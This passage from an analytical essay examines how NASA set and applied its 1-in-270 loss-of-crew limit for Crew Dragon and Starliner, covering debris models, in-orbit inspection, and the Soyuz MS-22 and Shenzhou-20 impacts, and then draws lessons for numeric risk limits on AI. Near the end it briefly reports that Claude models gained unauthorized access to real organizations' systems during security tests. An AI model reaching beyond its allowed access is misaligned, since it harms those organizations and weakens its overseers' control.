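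Only the review with the loosest limit counted the reduction in risk from inspection, which makes that limit looser still. Suppose that inspection removes 43% of the risk in orbit and that launch and re-entry together carry a 1 in 500 risk of losing the crew. A capsule that just reaches 1 in 150 with inspection would have a risk of about 1 in 98 without it, close to the Shuttle's 1 in 90. The safety office could reasonably have accepted such a capsule, but only if it was confident that the inspections would work.

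There are good reasons not to count inspection toward the loss-of-crew targets. Unlike a shield, inspection depends on a working arm, a correct reading of the images and then another vehicle, which NASA does not keep ready to launch. A program under pressure can also postpone a survey more easily than it can remove a shield. If a company could take credit for inspection in advance, it would have less reason to build a better capsule.

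However, the crew's actual risk depends on what people do during the mission. Nobody would estimate launch risk by assuming that controllers ignore the weather, and a crew is safer if it can find damage to its heat shield. Leaving inspection out of the estimate would also hide the benefit of a useful survey, and NASA might then spend money on heavier shields when better cameras would save more lives.

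NASA's separate limits for the vehicle and the mission can accommodate both arguments. An estimate that leaves out inspection shows how good the capsule is, while including inspection shows how much danger the crew faces. It is difficult to choose how much credit to give inspection. A high, untested value of d could bring the estimated mission risk to 1 in 270 without making anyone safer.

By late 2023, specialists had inspected most of the newer Dragons after their return, according to Hyde and colleagues. NASA could compare the marks they found with the images from orbit and count how many the cameras had missed. The test would be incomplete, because charring would hide some impacts on the side that gets hottest. Dangerous marks are so rare that the comparison would mostly involve small ones. Large marks are easier to see, so the result would probably underestimate how often the cameras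 find the dangerous ones.

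## How NASA judged and accepted the remaining risk

NASA documented that both commercial capsules met the loss-of-crew requirements in their contracts, Boeing's in August 2019 and SpaceX's in March 2020. For most of the preceding four years, its managers and safety advisers had feared that both would miss them. NASA has released few details of the final calculations, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from safer capsules and how much from the choice of inputs.

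### Years of expecting to miss the target

The Commercial Crew Program had treated loss of crew as a top risk since 2015, according to GAO. In January 2017 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reported that the capsules might not reach 1 in 270 without further mitigations, and a year later it thought even 1 in 200 would be a challenge for both SpaceX and Boeing. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* said the panel thought neither company was likely to meet its limits, but added that this did not make the vehicles unsafe. Both companies said in 2018 that they expected to comply.

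The program's managers were still worried about missing the loss-of-crew (LOC) target a year later. *Commercial Crew Program Status to the NASA Advisory Council* (Lueders, 2019) lists "Inability to meet LOC" as the program's top safety risk as of 28 March 2019, with a likelihood of 4 out of 5 and a consequence of 5 out of 5. The second risk was that a launch abort would drop a crew into seas too rough for a safe rescue, with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 5.

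The program also listed the inability to meet the LOC requirement as a risk to its other objectives, such as cost and schedule. It scored that risk only 3 and 3, and managers thought it was falling. They may have worried less about the program than about the crew because NASA could waive the requirement, which would let a capsule fly without making it safer.

The name of this risk is also odd, because it refers to missing a numerical target rather than to debris killing a crew. A program that defines its top safety risk this way can remove it from the list by changing the calculation, without reducing the danger from debris.

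The officials who judged the LOC evidence had a lot of other work and not much time. A company shows that it has met a requirement by sending NASA its evidence in a verification closure notice. In June 2019 GAO reported that the program was reviewing Boeing's notice for LOC and a draft of SpaceX's. By then the program had approved 69 of Boeing's 271 notices and 29 of SpaceX's 274, and it had to approve the rest before each company's first crewed flight. NASA had bought two more Soyuz seats, but these extended its access to the station only until September 2020.

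### Four tests for the same capsule

The result also depended on who did the assessment. The four assessments that GAO described in July 2018 differed in their debris model as well as in their limit and their treatment of inspection:

| Assessment | LOC limit | Debris model | Operational mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | Updated | Included |
| Commercial Crew Program office | 1 in 270 | Former | Excluded |
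| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | Updated for SpaceX, former for Boeing | Excluded |
| Program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | Updated | Excluded |

At the agency certification review, NASA gives final permission for a capsule to carry its crews. Before that review, the program office recommends whether to certify the capsule. The contracting officer decides whether a company has delivered what NASA paid for.

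In 2018, the contracting officer still considered 1 in 270 to be the contractual requirement. So when NASA introduced the looser limit of 1 in 200 in 2015, it may have changed the program's documents but not the contracts.

GAO gave two examples of how the assessments could conflict. The program might find that neither company met 1 in 270, while the agency review found that both met 1 in 150 with the help of inspection. Or the program might find that Boeing met 1 in 270 with the old debris model, while the agency review found that Boeing did not meet 1 in 150 with the new one.

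The second example would require a very large increase in the debris estimate. Suppose that launch and re-entry carry a risk of exactly 1 in 500, that debris causes all the risk in orbit, and that inspection removes 43% of it. A capsule that barely met 1 in 270 with the old model would miss 1 in 150 only if the new model raised its estimated debris risk nearly fivefold.

Smaller changes can produce other conflicts. In the next table, a hypothetical capsule has a risk in orbit of 0.16% with the old model and 0.32% with the new one, with the other assumptions unchanged.

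| Assessment | Limit | Calculated LOC value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program office | 1 in 270 | 1 in 278 | Pass |
| Boeing's contract | 1 in 270 | 1 in 278 | Pass |
| SpaceX's contract | 1 in 270 | 1 in 192 | Fail |
| Program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | 1 in 192 | Fail |
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | 1 in 262 | Pass |

This capsule would satisfy Boeing's contract and breach SpaceX's. It is unclear why the two contracts used different models.

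The best available debris model is the right one for deciding whether the capsule is safe enough, because the crew will fly through the debris that is actually there. The program office had to advise on that decision, but it planned to use the old model. There is a fair argument for using the old model to judge whether Boeing met its fixed-price contract, because NASA changed the calculation after Boeing had agreed to the target.

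GAO also objected to the dual role of the program's chief safety officer. He managed safety work within the program's budget and schedule while also acting as an independent check on the program, and he would have endorsed the decision to certify a capsule in both roles. NASA's overall head of safety acknowledged an inherent conflict, and in July 2018 the agency approved a policy that split the job in two.

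### GAO's recommendation and NASA's answer

Federal standards require an agency's managers to define, in specific and measurable terms, the risk they will tolerate. GAO thought NASA's four assessments did not meet this requirement. It recommended that NASA's safety chief, its head of human exploration, the program manager and the contracting officer agree on one approach and document it before certification.

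NASA only partly agreed with GAO's recommendation. It replied that the May 2011 memo already recorded how much risk it would tolerate, and that the program was accountable for meeting 1 in 270. If a capsule could not meet that value, the program would openly request a waiver as part of certification. NASA admitted that several documents with different limits could be confusing. GAO answered that NASA had not dealt with the main problem of which debris model to use and whether to count inspection. As of March 2019, NASA had taken no steps to follow the recommendation.

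GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented. The program determined how much LOC risk it would tolerate for each company's system and documented that each company had met the requirement in its contract. GAO originally wanted four officials to agree on a common approach, but GAO's entry for the recommendation describes separate decisions for each company, made by the program alone. The entry contains no LOC values and no debris model. It also gives only one date for each company, so it is unclear whether the program set the tolerance before it knew the result.

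GAO mentions no waiver for either company, and the program would not have needed one for a requirement it had recorded as met. Boeing's capsule was at the top of the program's risk list about five months before the program recorded it as compliant. Extra shielding, new evidence about how much damage the capsule could survive, or the use of the old debris model could each explain the change.

NASA has a separate process for accepting individual hazards. The program closes a risk once a company has fully dealt with it. If the company has tried everything and some risk remains, the program decides whether to accept it as part of the agency's rationale for flying.

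For example, the turbine wheels in SpaceX's rocket engines had cracked in the past, so SpaceX ran more tests and found a way to operate the engines that produced no cracks. The program accepted the remaining risk for the uncrewed test flight, but required another series of engine tests before a crew could fly. A reader of this decision can see the hazard and what SpaceX still had to do, but can't recover such judgments from an LOC value, which combines hundreds of them.

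### What the number is for

NASA officials disagreed about how to use LOC. The program manager repeatedly told GAO that it works best as a design tool. Comparisons between designs can be useful even if the LOC values are wrong. For example, if a debris model predicts twice the true flux at every size, the better of two shields still has the lower estimated risk.

The 2011 memo applied the number much more strictly, since a program that could not meet 1 in 150 would face a termination review. Agency officials told GAO that NASA had never before used LOC as a safety threshold. A threshold works only if the value is roughly right, and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had warned against assuming that.

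William Gerstenmaier, who chaired the certification reviews as NASA's head of human exploration, argued that trying to meet the loss-of-crew target could make a vehicle less safe. Extra shielding might do this by making the capsule heavier, which leaves the parachutes less margin if one of them fails. Suppose the shielding cuts the debris risk by 0.05 percentage points but raises the true parachute risk by 0.06. If the analysts' model includes only 0.01 of that increase, the calculated risk falls by 0.04 points while the crew's real risk rises by 0.01.

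These figures are invented, but the concern about parachutes was real. By April 2018 NASA had spent about $27 million on additional parachute tests for Boeing and $34 million on those for SpaceX. Tests like these can reveal problems missing from the model. Finding such a problem may make the LOC value worse while making the crew safer, because engineers can then fix it.

Gerstenmaier's argument is sound but limited, and it was convenient for an agency that expected to miss its target. It doesn't help distinguish a change that would harm the crew from one that is merely expensive. If officials can treat LOC as a requirement when the value meets the target and as a design tool when it doesn't, the target doesn't constrain them. GAO demanded a measurable tolerance to prevent this.

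The panel partly shared both concerns. It distrusted the absolute risk values, but it had also warned NASA against letting its own constraints decide how much risk was acceptable. These positions are compatible because an uncertain estimate is a reason to consider other evidence as well, not to abandon limits. The warning also applies to the 1 in 270 requirement itself, which NASA had defended to the panel as the best it could come up with.

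NASA could have satisfied GAO without treating the estimate as exact. Before seeing any results, it would have had to set the limit and choose the debris model, the mission length, the definition of failure and how much credit to give for inspection. The estimate would still have been uncertain, but nobody could have passed a capsule by switching to more favorable inputs.

### What the figure of 1 in 276 covered

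Before Demo-2, NASA estimated the risk of loss of crew at 1 in 276. Spaceflight Now updated *NASA review clears SpaceX crew capsule for first astronaut mission* (2020) with the agency's final risk numbers on 25 May, five days before the launch. Business Insider reported that SpaceX had beaten the requirement of 1 in 270 "for the entire mission".

The two values differ by 0.008 percentage points, or about 2% of the risk, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

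Public accounts of the figure also do not make clear which mission length NASA assumed, which debris model it used, or whether it gave credit for inspection. NASA planned for Demo-2 to last up to about 110 days, while the requirement is for 210. International Business Times attributed the figure to "various safety features and procedures", which may or may not include inspection.

The next table converts the 1 in 276 risk to its equivalent for a 210-day mission under four possible readings, with the same assumptions about launch, re-entry, debris and inspection as before.

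| If 1 in 276 was for | Vehicle alone, 210 days | With inspection, 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days without inspection | 1 in 276 | 1 in 342 |
| 210 days with inspection | 1 in 206 | 1 in 276 |
| 110 days without inspection | 1 in 196 | 1 in 266 |
| 110 days with inspection | 1 in 134 | 1 in 196 |

Crew Dragon met both the limit of 1 in 200 for the vehicle and the requirement of 1 in 270 for the mission if NASA calculated the figure for 210 days. If the calculation covered 110 days, the capsule would have missed both on a full-length mission, though only narrowly if the figure left out inspection. It would have met the threshold of 1 in 150 in all four cases, because the agency review counted inspection.

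The contract gives some reason to read the published 1 in 276 as a figure for 210 days. In 2018 the contracting officer described SpaceX's LOC requirement as 1 in 270, with the updated debris model and no credit for inspection, and in March 2020 the program documented that SpaceX had met the requirement. A capsule that just met this standard over 210 days would have a value of about 1 in 346 over 110 days, so 1 in 276 would be too high a risk for a 110-day figure.

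But if NASA had by then applied the looser limit of 1 in 200 to the contract, a capsule that just met it would have a risk of about 1 in 280 over 110 days, which is also very close to the published figure. The first reading fits the contracting officer's account better and also fits the direct comparison with 1 in 270, but the second remains possible.

NASA's record therefore supports the conclusion that SpaceX met its contractual requirement. Neither the published figure alone nor the earlier forecasts of failure show whether a 210-day mission met the 1 in 270 target.

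Demo-2 lasted 64 days. If the 1 in 276 estimate was for a 210-day mission, the estimated risk for the actual flight was about 1 in 401. NASA fully certified Crew Dragon in November 2020, after the Demo-2 capsule had returned.

### Starliner's estimate and its crewed test

The loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 295 often quoted for Starliner before its crewed test in June 2024 is unverified and hard to trace to NASA. If the figure is genuine, it probably describes a long mission. NASA planned the test to last eight days, and a capsule that only just met the limits of 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry and 1 in 270 overall would have a risk of about 1 in 480 on a flight that short.

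NASA recorded Boeing's compliance in August 2019, before Starliner first flew. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. On the crewed flight, five failed as the capsule approached the station, and it could not move forward to dock until the crew and controllers recovered some of them.

The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the independent investigation that NASA published in February 2026. Tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight without resolving the underlying problem, and the investigators concluded that it had mischaracterized the severity of the danger. Another thruster failed while the empty capsule was returning to Earth, leaving only one to control that direction of movement, and losing that one would have killed any crew aboard.

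Repeated failures with an unresolved cause are strong evidence that Starliner was more dangerous than an estimate for a mature, properly qualified vehicle would suggest. They do not prove that its LOC value of 1 in 270 was wrong, since no one died and even a capsule with an accurate value could have a bad flight. NASA accepted the investigators' finding that technical and leadership failures had created risks inconsistent with its safety standards for human spaceflight. Administrator Jared Isaacman said Starliner was less reliable for crew survival than other crewed vehicles.

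The danger on this flight came from thrusters, although debris had dominated the calculated risk. This fits the panel's warning that LOC is not an absolute measure. It also gives some support to Gerstenmaier's warning, but there is no evidence that work on debris took attention away from the thrusters.

The investigators found that NASA tolerated the problem for a different reason, which was that the program wanted two successful companies and so accepted more risk. Some interviewees thought NASA was being made to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The panel had warned about this kind of pressure.

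The requirement was also of little use for deciding how to bring the two astronauts home. Time's coverage of a press conference on 14 August 2024, when NASA was still debating whether to use Starliner, described 1 in 270 as the agency's acceptable risk for a 210-day stay. But that value is an average over a whole mission, calculated before launch. NASA needed to compare the danger of returning in a particular capsule with faulty thrusters against the danger of waiting for a Dragon, and even a good estimate for a normal Starliner mission could not have settled that.

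NASA does not expect Starliner to fly with a crew before 2028 and is uncertain when it will certify the capsule, as Wall reports in *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* (2026). The safety redesigns will take months or possibly years, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026). NASA and Boeing also plan additional crew missions and the certification of a new rocket, as Dodson explains in *NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans* (2026).

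The delay affects another GAO recommendation from 2018, that NASA document what it had learned from using LOC as a safety threshold so that later programs could benefit. NASA agreed and first planned to finish by May 2019. In August 2025, officials told GAO that they would do it after Boeing's certification review, which they then expected in early 2026. If NASA keeps to that order, it will not document its lessons from certifying Crew Dragon in 2020 until after Starliner's certification review.

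## What actual impacts on crew vehicles have shown

Since 2022, Russia's Soyuz MS-22 and China's Shenzhou-20 have each become unfit to carry their crews home while docked at a space station. Investigators blamed an impact in both cases. Both capsules faced the same danger from small particles as Crew Dragon during stays of about six months, although neither had to meet NASA's loss-of-crew limit of 1 in 270. These cases therefore offer a rough test of NASA's estimates and of its plans for dealing with damage in orbit.

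### The coolant leak on Soyuz MS-22

On 14 December 2022, NASA's broadcast of a planned spacewalk outside the ISS instead showed coolant spraying from a docked crew capsule. The leak continued for hours until no coolant was left, according to The Space Review's *Persistent cooperation on the space station*. Sergey Prokopyev and Dmitri Petelin, the cosmonauts preparing for the spacewalk, had arrived in the capsule in September with NASA's Frank Rubio, and all three expected to return in it in March.

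NASA's *Controllers Evaluating Soyuz After Successful Thruster Test* (2022) reported two days later that the capsule's thrusters still worked when controllers tested them. But engineers at Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, calculated that with three people aboard, the cabin would rise above 40 °C on the way down, with high humidity. They therefore judged the capsule unfit for a normal return but usable in an emergency, according to NASA's *International Space Station Operations, Soyuz Status Update*.

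NASA and Roscosmos ruled out a repair because spacewalkers could not easily reach the damage. They decided against sending an extra Dragon because each type of spacecraft needs crew equipment tailored to it. Roscosmos would instead launch the next Soyuz, MS-23, without a crew. Until it arrived, Rubio's seat went into the cargo area of the Crew Dragon already at the station. In an evacuation, he would have left with Dragon's own crew of four, and the Soyuz would have had one fewer person heating its cabin.

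Soyuz MS-23 docked on 26 February 2023, 74 days after the leak began. At NASA's estimated rate of one evacuation in 60 years, the chance of needing to evacuate during those 74 days was about 1 in 300. That is close to the total loss-of-crew risk NASA allows for a mission, although an evacuation in the hot Soyuz would not necessarily have killed anyone.

The damaged capsule landed empty on 28 March. Soyuz MS-23 did not bring the relief crew as planned, so Prokopyev, Petelin and Rubio had to stay until the next Soyuz brought one. They landed on 27 September after 371 days in space, about twice as long as planned.

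### Why investigators blamed a meteoroid

A survey with the station's robotic arm found a small hole with discoloured metal around it, but Roscosmos still had to determine whether it was impact damage or one of the radiator's own vent holes, according to *Hole spotted in leaky Russian Soyuz spacecraft*. The Geminid meteor shower was an early candidate for the cause of the leak because it was near its peak. Sergei Krikalev, who ran human spaceflight at Roscosmos, then said the impact had come from the other side, as Republic World (2022) reported. An early estimate put the hole at 0.8 mm across.

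In January 2023 Krikalev gave the hole's width as 2 mm. Ground tests suggested that a particle 1 mm across had made it at 7 km/s. He ruled out orbital debris, saying that an object with that speed and direction could not have stayed in orbit. He also ruled out the Geminids because of the direction. NASA's station manager, Joel Montalbano, accepted the conclusion that the particle was a micrometeoroid.

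Krikalev's argument that the particle was a meteoroid rather than debris depends on its direction as well as its speed. The station moves at nearly 8 km/s, so a particle that caught up with it from behind at a relative speed of 7 km/s would be moving at almost 15 km/s relative to the Earth. Anything faster than about 11 km/s at that altitude escapes from Earth orbit, so such a particle must have come from farther away. The argument would not work for a particle that came from the front, because debris often hits the station at 7 km/s or more. Without evidence about direction, debris would have been the better guess, since it is the larger risk at the station's altitude.

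A second leak cast doubt on this explanation on 11 February 2023, when the docked cargo ship Progress MS-21 also lost its coolant. Energia builds both Soyuz and Progress, and their cooling systems are similar, so the two ships might have shared a manufacturing fault that the replacement Soyuz might have had too. Krikalev had called the first impact "extremely unlikely", which made a second one within two months harder to accept as a coincidence.

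Some invented figures illustrate how much the second leak could matter. Suppose investigators put the chance of a shared fault at 5% after the first leak. Suppose also that such a fault had a 50% chance of causing another leak within two months, and that without a shared fault, an unrelated impact had a 1% chance of causing one in that time. A second leak would then raise the probability of a shared fault from 5% to over 70%.

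Roscosmos delayed the replacement Soyuz for a few days while engineers studied images of the Progress, then blamed an external impact for that leak as well. The replacement, Soyuz MS-23, then spent 213 days docked without a similar leak. This is some evidence against a design fault, but not against a fault limited to an earlier batch.

Nobody could examine either radiator on the ground, because the Progress burned up in the atmosphere and a Soyuz discards the section with its radiator before re-entry. An impact remains a plausible explanation for both leaks, but the evidence consists of images, calculations and tests on other hardware.

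### The cracked window on Shenzhou-20

On 4 November 2025, the day before Shenzhou-20's three crew members were due to leave China's Tiangong station, their commander, Chen Dong, checked the capsule, which had been in orbit for 194 days. According to David's *'Some of the cracks had penetrated through'*, Chen saw a triangular mark on a window and first thought it was a small leaf. The crew examined the mark with a pen-shaped 40× microscope normally used to check spacesuits. They found several cracks, some of which went all the way through the outer pane.

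Jia Shijin, the spacecraft's chief designer, thought a piece of debris less than a millimetre across had caused the cracks. He explained that, in the worst case, they could spread during re-entry until the outer pane came off. The inner glass that holds in the cabin air could then fail, letting the air out and high-speed gas in. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reports that engineers ran simulations and tests and had two research institutions do wind tunnel tests as an independent check.

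The worst case was not certain. Several Shuttle windows cracked without the loss of a vehicle, according to Slingshot's *Crisis Over*, though the windows of a small capsule like Shenzhou are more exposed to hot gas. The managers did not need the exact probability because they had a safer option. Shenzhou-21 had docked on 1 November with the next crew, so the Shenzhou-20 crew returned in that capsule and landed safely on 14 November, nine days late.

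This left the three new arrivals, Zhang Lu, Wu Fei and Zhang Hongzhang, with only the cracked capsule and a cargo ship. Zhang Lu described the next 11 days in 央视新闻's *面对面* (2026), an interview on Chinese state television. The crew held several unplanned drills for fires, loss of pressure and medical emergencies. In a real emergency they would have retreated to the Wentian module or another section they could seal off. They worked with extra care because they had no backup ship.

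China launched Shenzhou-22 without a crew on 25 November, and it docked the same day. It had been due to fly in April 2026. Since China started building the station, its policy has been to keep another spacecraft ready whenever it launches one, launch official He Pengju said in 红星新闻's *神舟二十号遇空间碎片撞击* (2026). The backup could launch within eight days, according to Physics World's *China's Shenzhou-20 crewed spacecraft return delayed by space debris impact*, but the launch came three weeks after the cracks were discovered. That included the time spent assessing the damage and deciding what to do.

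On 9 December, Zhang Lu rode the station's robotic arm to photograph the window from outside. He saw some fine cracks nearby that he had not seen from inside the capsule. According to northnews.cn's *神舟二十号飞船舷窗裂纹维修，细节披露！* (2026), the crew could not patch the outside because the window has to be smooth during re-entry. They instead installed a device inside the capsule to improve its heat protection and seal.

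Shenzhou-20 landed without a crew on 19 January 2026, after 270 days in orbit. Inspectors at the landing site found its exterior "generally intact" and its contents in good condition, David reports. The original crew would have flown before the repair, so the landing does not show whether they would have survived. The initial findings were too general to identify the particle. Laboratory analysis of the window could identify it if any residue survived re-entry. Such analysis was never possible for the Soyuz radiator.

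Zhang Lu's crew returned in Shenzhou-22 on 29 May 2026. They had stayed for 210 days, about a month longer than planned, partly to study the effects of a longer stay and use the extra supplies.

The impact also led engineers to strengthen the capsule's windows sooner. Shenzhou-23, launched on 24 May 2026, has two heat-resistant panes in each window where earlier capsules had one, plus another protective layer inside, according to Alwihda Info's *Shenzhou-23* (2026). Engineers had planned the upgrade for Shenzhou-24 but moved it up one spacecraft after the impact, CGTN (2026) reports. Designers therefore had a way to lower the risk from the windows before the impact but had not yet put it into service.

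### What the two crews depended on

In both cases, the damage killed no one immediately, the crew or controllers noticed it before anyone tried to return to Earth, and another spacecraft was available. One case involved more luck than the other.

The Soyuz leak was obvious, but the cracks in Shenzhou-20's window may have been there for weeks or months before Chen saw them. If the crew had needed to evacuate during that time, they would have re-entered in a damaged capsule without knowing it. A pit in the thermal protection on the capsule's sides would have been harder to find, because a window is one of the few outer surfaces that a crew can examine through a microscope from inside.

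The timing also helped, because two Shenzhou capsules are at the station at the same time only during a crew handover. If Chen had found the cracks mid-mission, his crew would have had to wait for a launch from Earth. Borrowing the next crew's capsule also shifted some of the risk to that crew. If Tiangong were as likely to need evacuating as NASA thinks the ISS is, the chance of an evacuation during the 11-day gap would have been about 1 in 2,000.

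Jan Osburg, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, contrasted China's quick launch with NASA's response to the problems on Starliner in 2024, and argued that space agencies need rescue capabilities in place before an emergency. Because China keeps a spacecraft ready, its crew was without a lifeboat for only 11 days. The ISS crew waited 74 days for a fully working Soyuz, even though the replacement was already being prepared for a later mission.

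These two successes are little evidence of how often a crew would survive such damage. If the chance of finding the damage and then getting home another way (d × r in the earlier estimate for inspection) were only 22%, two successes out of two would still happen about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with any chance from about 22% to 100%, at 95% confidence.

### How little a clean record proves

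If the risk of losing a crew is p on every mission, the chance of flying n missions without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. A bound of 1 in 270 therefore requires about 810 missions without a loss.

The missions flown so far fall well short of that. This table counts crews that came home from the ISS or Tiangong, leaving out the Shuttle and short private visits because they spent much less time docked. The Crew Dragon figure of 12 missions comes from NASA's auditors. The Shenzhou figure comes from *“神舟”破晓耀“东风”* (徐, 张 and 刘, 2026), which describes the landing on 30 November 2026 as the eleventh return of astronauts to the Dongfeng site, where all the Tiangong crews have landed.

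| Vehicle | Crews returned without a loss | 95% upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz, from the ISS, to July 2026 | 71 | 4.1%, or 1 in 24 |
| Crew Dragon, to June 2026 | 12 | 22%, or 1 in 4.5 |
| Shenzhou, from Tiangong, to November 2026 | 11 | 24%, or 1 in 4.2 |
| All three | 94 | 3.1%, or 1 in 32 |

The combined bound assumes all three vehicles are equally safe, which is unlikely. Even with that assumption, the bound is more than eight times the risk NASA permits. Crew Dragon has completed about two of these missions a year, so it alone would need around 400 years to complete 810.

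The count also depends on its starting date. These Soyuz flights began in 2000. A count of every station mission would include Soyuz 11, whose three crew members died in 1971 when their capsule depressurized on the way back from the Soviet station Salyut 1. Debris did not cause their deaths, but a loss-of-crew estimate covers every cause.

Damage that disables a capsule is more common than the loss of a crew, so it gives a little more information. About 96 capsules served these crews, including the two damaged ones and the two replacements. If impacts disabled two of them, the observed rate is 1 in 48, with a 95% range from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 13.

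Orion's designers calculated a 1 in 160 chance that an impact would end a 210-day station mission early. That figure is for a different capsule and uses the old debris model, but it is a useful comparison. At that rate, 96 missions would have 0.6 such impacts on average, with about a 12% chance of two or more. If a manufacturing fault caused the Soyuz leak, only one impact remains, and the chance of at least one is 45%. The actual events have therefore been somewhat more frequent than the Orion estimate suggests, but there are too few to show that it was wrong.

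By the same numbers, a low loss-of-crew estimate can depend heavily on rescue. The 1 in 270 requirement leaves 0.17% for risk in orbit. If impacts disabled capsules at a rate of 1 in 48, no more than about 1 in 12 of those impacts could end in a death without exceeding that limit. Detection and rescue would have to work at least 92% of the time, but two successes can establish only that they work at least 22% of the time. Dragon may be disabled much less often than 1 in 48, but its 12 missions are too few to tell.

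### Comparing predicted and observed impacts

Harmless marks are far more common than disabling hits, so they should allow a better test of the debris model. Analysts would need to predict how many marks a particular surface would have after its time in orbit, then compare that with the number inspectors found. Few published accounts of capsule inspections include both numbers.

Impacts can be hard to identify, as the inspection of an uncrewed Orion capsule after its first test flight in December 2014 showed. The capsule flew for about 4.5 hours and reached an altitude of 5,808 km. Inspectors first picked out 25 suspicious places on the tiles around its sides. After reviewing the images and looking again, they kept only six as possible impacts, the NASA Orbital Debris Program Office reports. A prediction of 12 impacts would have seemed too low or too high depending on which count was used.

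Those six marks were each about 0.5 to 1.9 mm long. Even if all of them were impacts, chance could produce a count of six when the expected number was anywhere from about 2 to 13. Six impacts in 4.5 hours would be more than 50 times the rate at which inspectors found marks on cargo Dragons. Orion passed through more crowded regions and had different surfaces, which might explain part of the difference. Some of its marks might also have had other causes, and the inspectors planned to look for traces of the particles with an electron microscope.

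The cargo Dragons offer better statistics. With 315 marks, chance alone gives an uncertainty of only about 11% either way, which is small enough to reveal a factor-of-two error in the model. But inspectors could miss many of the smallest marks, which would strongly affect the count because small particles are so common. Suppose inspectors missed the marks from every particle less than 20% above the minimum size used in the prediction. If particle numbers fall with size at the rate found earlier for the benchmark cube, inspectors would count about 44% fewer impacts than predicted, and even a correct model would appear to overestimate the debris.

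Marks on the Shuttle cannot independently test the model either, because NASA used them to build it. The fabric cover from the station can, but mostly for particles smaller than 1 mm. Even if the model agreed well with the damage to the cover, it could still be wrong about somewhat larger particles, such as the 1 mm particle blamed for the Soyuz leak.

Comparing a prediction with actual impacts also requires using the same definition of failure for both. Hyde, Lear and Cline (2025), in *MMOD Risk to the International Space Station*, used ORDEM 3.2 and the actual docking history of Soyuz and Progress to assess the risk to the station since 1998. Their main definition of failure was a hole through the wall of a pressurised module. Neither the Soyuz MS-22 leak, which came from a hole in a radiator and left the cabin's air intact, nor a crack confined to the outer pane of a window would count.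 They assessed the failure of other equipment separately. They did not include Crew Dragon or Starliner, so their results cannot be used to test the 1 in 276 risk that NASA calculated for Dragon.

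## What the debris case implies for numeric limits on AI risk

A numeric gate is a rule that forbids a developer to proceed when an estimated risk exceeds a fixed number. NASA's trouble with 1 in 270 suggests an argument against such gates for AI systems, whose risks also depend on conditions that no single company controls:

1. The total risk is the sum of a part the developer controls and a part its surroundings determine.
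2. At any acceptable cost, the part that depends on the surroundings cannot fall below a certain floor.
3. That floor can be higher than the gate.
4. When it is, no acceptable design can pass.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but even the debris case supports them only in part.

### The argument applied to crew vehicles

Adding the two parts works for a whole mission because an engine failure and an impact are separate ways to lose a crew. The impact risk itself is the flux of dangerous particles multiplied by the exposed area and the time in orbit, so it can't be split into two parts that add. A better shield makes fewer particles dangerous, so SpaceX and Boeing could lower this risk without removing any debris.

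The floor therefore depends on a judgement about cost as well as on the number of particles. When a developer says external conditions make a risk target impossible to meet, it is worth asking how much it was willing to spend or give up to meet it.

Whether the lowest achievable risk was above the limit depends on the limit. Constellation's engineers concluded that they could not reach 1 in 1,000, and a rough comparison with the Shuttle supports them. The evidence that 1 in 270 was unachievable is weaker, and nobody has shown that it was. NASA expected for years that both commercial capsules would miss their contract requirements, then recorded that they had met them.

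A mission might pass a numeric gate even when no capsule design does. NASA could inspect the capsule in orbit, bring it home sooner or decide not to fly it. The argument rules out designs, but a gate usually applies to a decision, which can include these measures.

### What plays the part of debris for AI

The closest counterpart to debris flux is the number of people who want to misuse an AI system. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors among the factors that determine a model's risk, along with society's preparedness. A model that can explain how to make a toxin is more dangerous if many competent people want to poison others, and less so if hospitals and police are prepared to respond.

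Models from other developers are also part of the surroundings. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Another company's safeguards then prevent less harm, because an attacker they stop can use the published model instead.

The third counterpart is how people connect a system to the world. A model that only answers questions can do less damage than one with access to a company's files or the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open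 internet.

Anthropic had more control over that connection than SpaceX has over debris. An outside partner had built the tests, but Anthropic was using them on its own models and could have checked the network. A rule that exempts risk from the surroundings has to prevent developers from counting their own mistakes as part of that risk.

As with debris, the risk of misuse is a matter of multiplication, here of the number of people who try to do harm by how much the model helps them. If the model gives them no useful help, this risk is zero however many of them there are. A developer can also keep a dangerous model from the public, which leaves only the risks of theft and of the company's own use. A developer can therefore always meet a limit on the harm its own model causes, as long as it is willing to stop.

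If a rule allows a model's release only when the total risk from everyone's models is below a limit, a developer may be unable to meet it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit is a 0.3% chance per year of a catastrophic cyberattack, and that other companies' models already create a 0.5% chance. The total would then exceed the limit even if the developer's new model added no risk.

| Decision | Total risk per year | Risk added by the model |
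|---|---|---|
| Do not release | 0.50% | None |
| Release with strong safeguards | 0.51% | 0.01 points |
| Release with weak safeguards | 0.55% | 0.05 points |

Every option, including not releasing the model, breaks the 0.3% limit, so the limit cannot help the developer choose. NASA never had this problem, because a capsule that stays on the ground puts no crew at risk. A limit of 0.02 percentage points on the added risk would allow the release with strong safeguards and forbid the one with weak safeguards. Koessler and colleagues give an example of this kind of limit, in which an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

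### Where the comparison fails

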